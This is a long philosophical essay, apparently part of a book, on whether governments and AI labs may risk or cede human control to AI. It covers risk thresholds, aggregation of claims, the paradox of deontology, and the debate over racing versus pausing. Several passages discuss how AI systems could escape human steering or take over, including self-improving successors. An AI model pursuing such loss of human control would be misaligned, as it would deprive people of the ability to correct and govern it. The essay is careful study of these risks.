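Patrick Hawley replies in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) that you should first rule out every option that exceeds the limit, then choose the best of those that remain. You can't shoot both skiers, so you shoot one and save ten people. Lee-Stronach objects that this can rule out every sensible option. Suppose a doctor has thirty patients, each 90 percent likely to benefit from drug A and otherwise likely to be harmed by it. Drug B is much worse for all of them, so A is plainly the best treatment for each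 patient. But the chance that A suits all thirty is only 4 percent, so even a very lax rule that forbids only actions more than 95 percent likely to harm someone stops the doctor from giving everyone A.

Hawley's method works better for control, since every risk is a risk of the same loss. Ministers with a list of 10,000 proposed deployments could rule out every combination with a combined risk above 1 in 10,000 and approve the ten deployments that would save the most lives. But proposals arrive one at a time. If the ministers approve ten scheduling systems in January, they won't be able to approve a system in June that could cure a cancer without exceeding the limit. And if the risk is already above the limit before they approve anything, the method rules out every option.

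Tarsney would judge each choice by itself. A deontologist who refuses to lie now, even to avoid telling five lies later, already declines to add up wrongs across choices. Tarsney tests the idea with a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If one person may run this risk, a thousand strangers may each run it, even though at least one innocent person will almost certainly die. Then one person may presumably run it a thousand times in a lifetime, or a thousand times at once by pressing one button. After a few more steps, the absolutist has to approve of knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000.

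Tarsney thinks the least bad place to draw the line is between making a thousand choices with one button and making a single choice to run all thousand risks. He admits that this has strange results. A parliament could approve 10,000 deployments if it was able to accept or reject each one, but not if it had to accept or reject them all together, even though the danger would be the same.

He also considers stopping earlier, by giving each person a lifetime "moral risk budget", but finds it implausible that someone could be forbidden to take a risk merely because of risks taken before. That objection is fair when each risk threatens a different victim, but much weaker when they all threaten the same one. Employers keep a running total of nuclear workers' radiation exposure, and a worker who reaches the limit must stop, however safe the next shift would be. A society could keep a similar total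 for its risk of losing control of AI.

### Many firms

Now suppose that 1,000 firms make ten deployments each. Each firm's combined risk is just under 1 in 10,000, so even a rule that adds up the risks from all of a firm's deployments will permit them. The industry's combined risk is still 9.5 percent.

Changing which risks each firm must count is a hard way to fix this, as Huemer's example of juries shows. Suppose juries must keep the risk of punishing the innocent below a fixed limit. If they have to include the risks taken by all other juries, the standard of proof will rise with every trial until nobody can be convicted. If they count only their own risks, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent certainty next time, while a new juror needs 95. For AI firms, the first method would let early firms use up the whole allowance of risk,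 and the second would favor the firms with the shortest histories.

Derek Parfit discussed a related problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but each can say that nobody would feel any difference if he stopped. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

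AI firms have a weaker excuse than Parfit's torturers. A single firm's deployment might cause the entire disaster, so its 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so adds to the danger whatever other firms do. Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when people take them very many times. His torturers are more like firms that each make a country slightly more dependent on AI, since no single firm could then cause the loss of control.

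### Who shares out the risk

A shared risk budget would set one limit on total risk and divide it among everyone. Space exploration provides a precedent. In the 1960s, the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) aimed to keep the chance of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth below 1 in 1,000 for the whole period of exploration, and each spacefaring country had a share of that risk. But estimates of a mission's risk depended on guesses, such as how likely a microbe was to grow on Mars, and lower guesses allowed more missions. In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced the calculations with requirements for different types of mission.

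An AI budget would have the same weakness, and firms would have more to gain from low estimates. They could also split one danger into several smaller ones, as officials could with the alliance's risk. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) imagines two commanders who each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. They follow a rule that ignores possibilities below 0.3 percent. If the first missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so its commander may not fire. If the second went astray, it would hit one of two buildings, holding 99 and 101 civilians. The chance of hitting each is 0.2 percent, so its commander may ignore both possibilities and fire.

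Barrington would apply the limit to an act's total expected harm, which would stop both tests. But a firm could still split the act, for example by presenting one hospital system as separate products for scheduling, records and triage, each with a third of the risk.

Licences would let a regulator catch this if it kept a running total. A volume from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the same problem in drinking water. No single chemical is allowed to pose a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year, but the water may contain hundreds of chemicals. With 500 at that level, the total risk would be about 1 in 20,000 a year. British radiation rules limit public exposure to 1 millisievert a year, but planners allow no more than 0.3 from any new source, which leaves room for other sources.

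An AI regulator could also set the risk limit for each licence according to how many licences it expected to issue. Lee-Stronach defends a similar idea, that the right threshold is whichever one gives the best results when people follow it as a rule. If firms responded by splitting their products into smaller ones, the regulator would have to issue more licences than it had planned, and the limit would no longer keep the total risk down.

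A limit on the total risk of a programme would remove the incentive to split it into separate acts, but firms could start a new programme whenever the old one reached its limit. The regulator would have to group activities that could fail together, for example by treating everything built on one model as a single programme, even if twenty companies sold the products.

The last option is to require each firm to count other firms' risks as well as its own. This needs no central budget, but it rewards firms for deploying early and for hiding their plans. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that any rule for disregarding small risks will either disregard some that matter, even someone's certain death, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information. A firm that had to count everyone's risks would face the second problem, because it can't see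 its rivals' test results. Courts could also hardly enforce the duty by fining firms after people had lost control of AI.

So each of these rules needs someone who can inspect all the firms and refuse the next deployment. A government could do this within one country. If a failure in one country could end human control in others, governments would have to agree on a common total, and each would have a reason to claim that its own systems were safe.

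### An act, a firm or an era

Whether to judge risks one choice at a time or together depends mainly on whom the constraint protects. If ceding control is wrong because of what it expresses about the person who does it, it makes sense to judge each choice alone, as Tarsney does. If it is wrong because it takes something from a people, they have reason to care about the total chance of losing it. Lee-Stronach suggests that when a risk falls equally on a whole population, as with a nuclear disaster, an official may care only about the chance that it happens, whatever the cause.

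On either view, a firm is a poor unit for limiting risk, because splitting a company in two adds a firm without changing the danger to citizens. Firms are convenient for assigning blame and collecting fines, so a regulator might still give each one a share of a limit that applies to everyone collectively.

Governments have the best claim to manage the total risk, because on Locke's account they hold power in trust for the people who would lose it. They would still have to decide what period the total should cover. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows the same 9.5 percent risk over 1,000 years as the 10,000 deployments. If each generation received a new allowance, the risk would add up in the same way, and the last generations would bear the consequences of all the earlier risks.

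If the yearly risk of losing control of AI starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every ten years as safety methods improve, the total risk over all future time is only about 1 in 500. If the yearly risk stays at 1 in 10,000, people will almost certainly lose control eventually. A government that wants to protect every later generation therefore has to show that the risk is falling fast enough, or be prepared to stop using the systems that create it.

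## Whether benefits to many people can outweigh the constraint

A government that keeps the total risk low still has to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Someone who weighs control against other goods decides by adding up the benefits to millions of people, a method some philosophers reject. Their reasons seem to count against trading control away, but they also support the claims of the patients who would die without the AI.

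### Why some philosophers refuse to add

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because five deaths seem worse than one. Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to the one, David, and that someone tries to persuade him to give it up. David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His death is worse for him than the deaths of five strangers, and none of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek writes that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's having a migraine, and concludes that numbers alone give nobody a duty to save the five.

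On Taurek's view, neither side in the alliance example can appeal to numbers. The ministers couldn't argue that 2 million patients matter more than one, or that a billion citizens do.

T. M. Scanlon also rejects adding up different people's claims, for a different reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf, so they can't pool their objections. In his best-known case, Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped under fallen equipment and getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they must do so, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Unlike Taurek, he lets numbers break ties between equally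 strong claims, so he would give the drug to the five.

Comparing claims one by one would also require saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paraplegia. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a less strict view, partial aggregation. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and chooses the side with the larger total.

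On Voorhoeve's test, many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if you could permissibly put your own smaller claim ahead of a stranger's larger one. You may spend your money on avoiding paraplegia even if it could have saved a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but you may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, 64 percent agreed with both conclusions, and only 4 percent thought enough cases of either could outweigh a death. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

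### Chains of choices

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that people who refuse to add up harms to different people can't do so consistently. Enough severe mutilations, he says, would be worse than one death. Enough cases of some slightly lesser injury would be worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If each step is right and "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. To reject a step, one must hold that a single case of some harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly lesser harm. Norcross doubts that anyone can honestly believe this even about death, since it would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

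Norcross adds that people already accept such trades. A higher speed limit is more convenient for many drivers and kills a few of them. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) gives a shorter chain. It is better for one person to die than for 5 million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. Most people would run that risk to get rid of a day-long headache. So one death seems better than 5 million headaches.

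Voorhoeve can resist the long chain because his principle is about whom to help, not about which outcome is worse. Whether a claim is relevant depends on which claims it competes with. A lost finger may be relevant to a lost arm, and a lost arm to a death, even if a lost finger is not relevant to a death.

*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) describes a harder case, devised by the philosopher Joe Horton. You walk down a very long corridor of buttons. Pressing a button cures one person's headache but gives someone else a ticket in a lottery, and the holder of the winning ticket will die. There are as many tickets as buttons. Pressing one button seems fine, just as it is fine to drive out to buy someone aspirin, even though driving slightly endangers other people. But if you may press each button, you can apparently press them all, and then someone is certain to die to cure other people's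 headaches, which partial aggregation forbids.

Wu replies that a series of permissible choices can add up to an impermissible one, even when no lives are at stake. Suppose you like tea and coffee in such different ways that adding a dollar to either wouldn't settle which you prefer. On Monday you choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday you choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. Each choice was reasonable, but you could have had the same two drinks and two dollars more. Wu's reply saves partial aggregation from contradiction, but it doesn't help the person in the corridor, who has to stop somewhere and has no reason to stop at one button rather than the next.

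Horton raises another problem for partial aggregation in *Always Aggregate* (2018), and Hart explains it with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024). Ward A has one dying patient, and ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. A director who can treat only one ward should choose A, because losing a finger is too minor to count against a life. Then 100 people who are about to lose a limb arrive in ward A, and five more arrive in ward B. Under some versions of partial aggregation, the director should now switch to B, because five limbs outweigh the life and 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 limbs. Hart agrees that this is absurd, since ward A gained far more patients than ward B, but shows that other versions avoid this result.

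Every version has a milder problem, which is that two groups that would each win separately can lose when merged. Hart accepts this because claims can affect one another, just as the better team isn't always the one with the better player in every position. For the alliance, the right decision could then depend on which services the ministers put into the same agreement, and a company that wanted them to sign could exploit this.

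### The patient and the citizen

If headaches can't outweigh a life, perhaps convenience and extra income can't outweigh control, however many people enjoy them. But this argument protects control only if each citizen would lose something much more serious than convenience. Under version 2 of the agreement, each of the alliance's billion citizens gives up only a tiny share in control, while a patient who goes without a cure dies. If the ministers compare the patient with each citizen in turn, the patient always has the stronger claim. Scanlon's approach therefore seems to imply that they should sign, even if the AI would save only one person.

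Someone who weighs the constraint against other benefits at least adds up what the citizens lose. In this table, a loss is relevant to a death if it is at least a tenth of the value of a life, a threshold chosen only for illustration.

| Loss to each citizen, as a share of a life's value | Adding all claims | One by one | Partial aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about a month of life) | Sign | Sign | Sign |
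| 1% (about ten months) | Refuse | Sign | Sign |
| 20% (about 16 years) | Refuse | Sign | Refuse |

When each citizen loses 1 percent, the losses add up to 10 million lives, five times as many as the AI saves. Under partial aggregation, none of these losses counts, because none is serious enough by itself. Within this range, defenders of control who refuse to add up small losses therefore can't give the patients their best reply, which is that the citizens lose more in total.

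### Whether control comes in shares

Defenders of control can deny that citizens hold it in shares. A country's independence, for example, belongs to the country as a whole and isn't divided among its inhabitants. If a people has its own claim to control, the ministers should compare the patient's claim with that of the whole people. But David's question, "Worse for whom?", applies to the people too. Scanlon lets only individuals object, and Nozick's remark that there are only individual people was a reason for refusing to add up claims across people. Defenders of control who use that remark against the patients must also accept it when it counts against the citizens.

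They could instead hold that the whole of a joint good matters to each person. Everyone in a town, for example, benefits from all of its clean air. Likewise, each citizen may have a much larger interest in living in a self-governing society than in casting one vote. This view fits the one-by-one method, though it is hard to say how large that interest is.

Pettit's idea of domination supports a stronger version. A slave is no less dominated when the master owns a second slave. Likewise, each citizen is wholly subject to an AI that nobody can remove, however many others are too. This is a good reason not to divide the loss by a billion. However, a citizen of a democracy can't remove the government alone either. She loses her place among the people who could remove it together. Even complete subjection is usually less bad than death, since most people who live under dictators would rather go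 on living, so the patient still has the stronger claim in a strict one-by-one comparison.

On partial aggregation, the citizens' claims may outweigh the patients'. Many people would say that you ought to give up your vote to save a stranger's life, but that you needn't accept a ruler whom you and your fellow citizens can never remove. If they are right about the ruler, each citizen's claim is relevant and the claims can be added up. With 500 citizens for every patient, the ministers should then refuse.

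A believer in the side constraint can also reject the whole comparison, because Voorhoeve's principle is about whom to help with public money, whereas ministers who sign version 2 take something from the citizens. Similarly, a surgeon may not take a healthy person's kidney without consent to save a dying patient, even though the patient would lose far more. This is the best answer for someone who thinks control belongs to the citizens in the way a kidney belongs to its owner, but it relies on that claim of ownership and not on the argument about headaches.

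### Before and after the outcome

In practice, the ministers wouldn't know who most of the 2 million patients would be. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that people should judge claims by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), who criticises this view in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but permanently paralyse one leg in each child. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

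If the government chooses the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will probably die, and each of them will then have a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg by the other vaccine. Beforehand, though, the riskier vaccine is better for every child. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, it offers each child 9.99 on average instead of 8. Scanlon originally judged claims by the outcome, but he changed his mind and credited an early version of Frick's paper.

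In version 2 of the agreement, signing is like choosing the vaccine that paralyses, because everyone loses something and the 2 million survive. Refusing is like choosing the riskier vaccine, because everyone keeps control but each citizen has a 1 in 500 chance of being among the dead. If the ministers judge claims after the outcome, the dead have the strongest complaint, so the ministers should sign unless AI rule is at least as bad as death. If they judge claims beforehand, they should refuse whenever each citizen would lose more than 0.2 percent of a life's value under AI rule. The weigher reaches the same limit, although Frick's method never adds one person's benefit to another's.

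In version 1, each citizen has a 1 in 500 chance of being saved and shares a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing control. Someone who judges claims before the outcome is known should almost certainly sign, because signing is better for every citizen unless living under the AI would be more than 20 times as bad as dying.

This changes once the ministers know some of the patients. A woman who already has an incurable cancer will almost certainly die without the AI, so even beforehand her claim is stronger than any healthy citizen's. She could demand that the ministers sign version 2 as well. Frick accepts this kind of result for vaccines. He would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children doctors had already identified, and choose the one that paralyses instead. Rüger asks what happens if a computer fault destroys the list of names. Each child's risk is now 0.1 percent as far as anyone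 can tell, so Frick has to accept the vaccine he rejected, although the same 1,000 children will die. By the same reasoning, the ministers could change what they ought to do by not looking at medical records.

Frick admits a related problem. Here Jones is a miner trapped underground, and the money for rescuing him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones because nobody else's claim is as strong. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his principle goes too far and that the total loss of life must also count. The alliance faces a more extreme version of this problem. The principle would let ministers put a billion people's self-government at a 1 in 10,000 risk to cure one known patient.

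Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, discusses a similar choice. A philanthropist can pay either for treatment that will save ten dying patients or for AI safety research. The research would halve a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, so it would save 50 lives on average. Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up different people's benefits should still choose the patients. Beforehand, the research improves each inhabitant's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. Afterwards, it will almost certainly have saved nobody, because the 100 million would all die together or not at all. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charitable giving and also favours helping people now over reducing existential risk.

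Curran's method of judging claims afterwards, which discounts each complaint by how unlikely it is, would favour signing version 1. But suppose the alliance consisted of 10,000 towns, each with its own AI and an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of losing control. The chance that at least one town lost control would be 63 percent, so somebody would probably have a serious complaint. If one AI ran everything, the chance that anyone had such a complaint would fall to 1 in 10,000. The single system would therefore be much less objectionable under Curran's method, even though a town that lost control could get help from the 9,999 others, while a billion people who lost control together would have nobody to help them. Anyone who values control as a way to recover from mistakes should reject that conclusion.

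If the ministers refused to discount unlikely complaints, they could hardly permit anyone to drive. Fried (2011) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that societies can regulate everyday risks only by making trade-offs that consider how many people are affected. That seems right for governments, which impose small risks on millions of people whenever they build a road. The argument gives the alliance a strong reason to add up claims in version 1, but a weaker one in version 2, where the loss of control is certain.

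### What evidence could settle

If a narrower AI system could cure the same patients, those patients would have no claim to version 2, and the one-by-one comparison would no longer favour it. Studies of people who have lived under prosperous, fairly gentle dictatorships could help show how much a citizen loses when nobody can remove the ruler. Medical records could show how many of the patients doctors can already identify, and engineers could investigate whether a failure would affect every town at once.

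But no study could establish whether a billion small losses outweigh a large one, whether a people has a claim of its own, or whether to judge claims before or after we learn who is harmed. Two ministers could agree on every fact about version 2 and still vote differently, because one is thinking of a citizen who doesn't yet know whether she will fall ill, and the other of a patient who has died.

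## Breaking the constraint to prevent a worse loss of control

So far the ministers have had to choose between control and lives, but control can be at stake on both sides. Suppose two neighbouring alliances are about to sign permanent agreements like version 2, and the ministers' alliance can stop them only by signing its own and letting its AI intervene. If ceding control is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid one alliance from doing it when that would prevent two others from doing the same.

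### The paradox of deontology

Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology. Samuel Scheffler gave the standard statement of it in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). A constraint forbids an act even when it would prevent several other acts of the same kind and nothing else important would follow. But people who accept the constraint presumably think such acts are bad, so Scheffler asked how it can be rational to forbid one that would reduce the total. He didn't think people must always do what is best overall, because he allowed them to give extra weight to their own projects, but he could find no good rationale for constraints.

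In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Amartya Sen instead counts respect for rights among the goals that people should promote. In his example, Donna learns that a gang plans to beat up her friend Ali, and the police won't help. To find out where to warn him, she has to break into another man's room. A strict constraint forbids the break-in, but Sen allows it because it is a small violation that prevents a much worse one. A government that treated self-government this way would sign to stop its two neighbours, provided it was confident that signing would work.

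Defenders of constraints have several replies besides Nozick's point that people aren't resources for one another. Thomas Nagel's reply focuses on the person who acts. Someone who twists a child's arm to make her grandmother hand over the car keys has to aim at the child's pain, and twist harder if it doesn't hurt enough. Nagel thinks being guided by evil in this way is specially wrong. But suppose you poisoned five people yesterday and could save them today only by killing a sixth. You would be aiming at one death instead of five, yet most people think you still may not kill.

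Frances Kamm bases the constraint on the victim's status. She argues that if morality forbids killing one person to stop five murders, everyone has a higher status than if others were sometimes allowed to kill them for a good cause. This includes the five, whose murderers wrong them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that people might also have a higher status if others weren't allowed to ignore their need for rescue. Philippa Foot rejected the assumption behind the puzzle, that there is a best overall state of affairs that everyone has reason to bring about.

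None of these replies has persuaded everyone, but under Kamm's, the alliance's citizens have a clear complaint, because they would lose their self-government so that foreigners could keep theirs.

### Getting there first

A developer who fears that superintelligence will escape human control can still argue that they should build it, because otherwise a less careful rival would get there first. Governments make a similar argument about other countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that America can't pause because China won't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead.

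In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described two similar cases. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic. Jim, a traveller, meets a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers but will free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams doubted that George should take the job, but thought Jim probably should shoot.

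The race resembles Jim's case. The villager Jim shoots would have died anyway, so Jim doesn't sacrifice him for people who would otherwise have been better off. Likewise, if a careless lab would lose control for all of humanity, a careful lab that runs a smaller risk isn't sacrificing one group for another. Kamm's and Nozick's replies are therefore weaker here than in the case of the three alliances. Also, a careful lab that means to stay in charge risks losing control but doesn't cede it, and some constraints forbid only ceding it.

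But Jim can see the captain's gun, whereas the lab relies on a forecast of what its rival will do. The lab may also make everyone else in the race move faster by joining it, while Jim's shot doesn't make the captain seize more villagers.

### The exchange over SURA

Scott Alexander, the blogger who finds handover plausible, defended staying in the race in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's account of the position, which makes three demands of anyone who takes the alignment problem seriously:

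- Companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others carry on.

Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause. He thinks it will probably fail, and according to Mowshowitz's summary, he expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from Plan C, his name for everything else. Under Plan C, the careful companies build a lead and use it to make their AI safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. SURA would take the careful people out of the race, so Alexander thinks it would give up Plan C for a slightly better chance at Plan A, or perhaps no better chance.

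Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says it has no influence on his views. He argues that safety measures take money and time, so firms can adopt them only if they have a lead. If the leaders paused now, the firms behind would catch up, and companies would take more risks. He also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause would become permanent. This is a problem for Plan C as well, because a lab using up its lead would not know when its AI was safe enough to release.

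On 28 November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin 2026), claiming only medium confidence. He thinks Plan C is more thoughtful in tone than the openly nationalist case for racing but amounts to the same thing, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that the bad guys don't get there first.

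Buterin borrows his main objection from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of asymmetric, because any lab can adopt it, including one that is wrong about its own virtue. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warns that if several labs adopted it, each might treat the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. He also doubts that the leader could stay in control of its system under that pressure. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also doubts rivals would cooperate once one of them had pulled ahead.

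Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools widely, so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, between several jurisdictions. He presents SURA and quietly leaving the field as options for workers who find their employer's research too dangerous.

Alexander replied that, as he had said many times, he wanted a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. If both attempts fail, he doesn't see why the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A second group arms to overthrow it first, promising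 to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too.

Pace's comparison is closer than the Ukraine one in one respect, because the careful lab's AI might endanger everyone, while Ukraine's weapons don't endanger the Ukrainians they protect. But the government in his comparison can stop both groups, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can. A person could consistently want governments to shut down every lab and still hope that the more careful one stays ahead until they do.

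### Facts and principles in the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Alexander's plan needs a lead long enough to be useful, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety. If so, Plan C would achieve very little. But CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, which it could hardly have done from outside the industry. Mowshowitz disputes that quitting hurts Plan C. He thinks the effect is uncertain and expects reasonable forms of SURA to help a little.

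In at least one public resignation of this kind, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, but he also believes the company is trying its best. So two people who take the danger seriously can judge the same company differently.

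No amount of evidence would settle some other disagreements. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist but finds it hard to deny that building something that might kill everyone is evil by deontological standards. Alexander's reply to the race is closer to Sen's view, because he asks which choice leaves the least danger overall. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would still work well if everyone acted that way, and Plan C fails this test because every lab thinks it is the careful one. Even if a lab really were safer and had a year's lead, Buterin would presumably still object to a plan that relied on its word.

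### Pausing on conditions

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a pause. A lab could instead stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other lab followed.

Suppose a careful lab would have a 20 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it first, and its rival would have a 50 percent chance. If the careful lab keeps racing, it wins 60 percent of the time, so the total risk is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50, or 32 percent. If it stops for good and the rival continues, the risk is 50 percent. If both stop, the risk is 5 percent. If the careful lab pauses and later resumes, it loses some of its lead and wins only half the time, so the risk is 35 percent.

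| Chance that the rival also stops | Keep racing | Stop for good | Pause, and resume if the rival doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| 40% | 32% | 32% | 23% |
| 80% | 32% | 14% | 11% |

Stopping for good reduces the danger only if the rival is more than 40 percent likely to follow, but the threshold for a conditional pause is just over 10 percent. A rival may also be more willing to follow a conditional pause, since it can't win by waiting. But Irving warns that a conditional pause isn't always easier to arrange. The company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

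Racing may also make everyone less careful. If competition raised the lab's own risk to 40 percent and the rival's to 70, racing would carry a total risk of 52 percent, and stopping would be safer even if the rival never followed. Someone who believes in a side constraint can't settle the matter with this table alone, but anyone who defends racing as the lesser evil needs estimates on which racing is less risky than stopping.

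### Autonomous weapons

Dario Amodei argues that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. His argument has the same structure as that of a lab in a race, except that the democracies would be responding to something an adversary has done, while the lab acts on what its rival might do.

Many countries once treated poison gas this way. When they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war, they reserved the right to use gas against any country that used it first. This makes sense if a ban is a bargain, because one side's breach releases the other. It makes less sense if the ban is meant to protect the dignity of the people under attack, as in Christof Heyns's argument against autonomous weapons, because an enemy conscript doesn't lose his claim to dignity when his government buys those weapons.

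There is often a narrower response. Since the ICRC's ethical concerns are mainly about weapons that target people, a democracy could use autonomous systems to shoot down drones and missiles without breaking a ban based on dignity. An army could also withdraw autonomous weapons after the war, though it might not want to. Even a ban that countries have kept for years may not last once they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia.

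### When nobody can keep control

Some people think humans will lose control whatever anyone does. Mowshowitz comes close to this view in *Being Against Handoverism*, where the only alternative he considers no worse than handover is not building superintelligence. He notes that even Boaz Barak's plan to use AI to keep other AI in check would need a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" and that very strong forces will push towards handover once superintelligence exists.

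Alexandr Wang of Meta doubts that people could steer AI systems that build their own successors without human help. He wrote on 22 November that this process could eventually outpace people, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026). Elon Musk endorsed the warning, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, pointed out that current systems still fail at many routine tasks that children can manage. LeCun's point is a reason to expect more time before such systems arrive, but it doesn't show that people could steer the process once it began.

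Mowshowitz's conclusion depends on someone building superintelligence, and Wang's depends on nobody restricting self-improvement, so neither shows that people are bound to lose control. A lab that builds such a system and then finds it can't keep control is no more excused than a surgeon who drinks before an operation and then can't hold the knife steady.

Suppose, though, that people will lose control whatever they do. Philosophers usually hold that people can't have a duty to do the impossible, so a duty to keep control would lapse. But a duty not to cede control would remain, because a minister can always refuse to sign it away. Similarly, a doctor who can't save a dying patient still may not kill him. Refusing might achieve very little, however, and someone who weighs control against other goods would try to get the best terms while people still had something to bargain with.

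"Others will cede it" is a different claim. If it is true, each government and company can still refuse, but refusing won't be enough. That brings back Scheffler's puzzle. Refusing may be enough if everyone does it, because one lab can't end the race but all the labs and their governments could. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, treats the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things that safety depends on, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk. A society can improve that ability, so a lab that says nobody can stop has some duty to help make stopping possible. Some of the people building AI seem to want this. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, told *The New York Times* that some in San Francisco hope an external force will stop them because they feel unable to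 stop on their own.

### Whether rivals follow, and whether anyone can check

The race argument assumes that one side's restraint won't change what the other side does. Past arms races give mixed evidence for this. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Within two months the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a test ban treaty with the United States. Kennedy's announcement was a conditional pause of the kind Irving recommends, though it came after years of negotiation. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme.

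Countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but the ban on biological weapons had no inspections. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to check them.

AI has features of both. A large training run needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what its chips are doing, and a discovery that makes training cheaper could fit in a short document. A limit on very large training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a limit on research.

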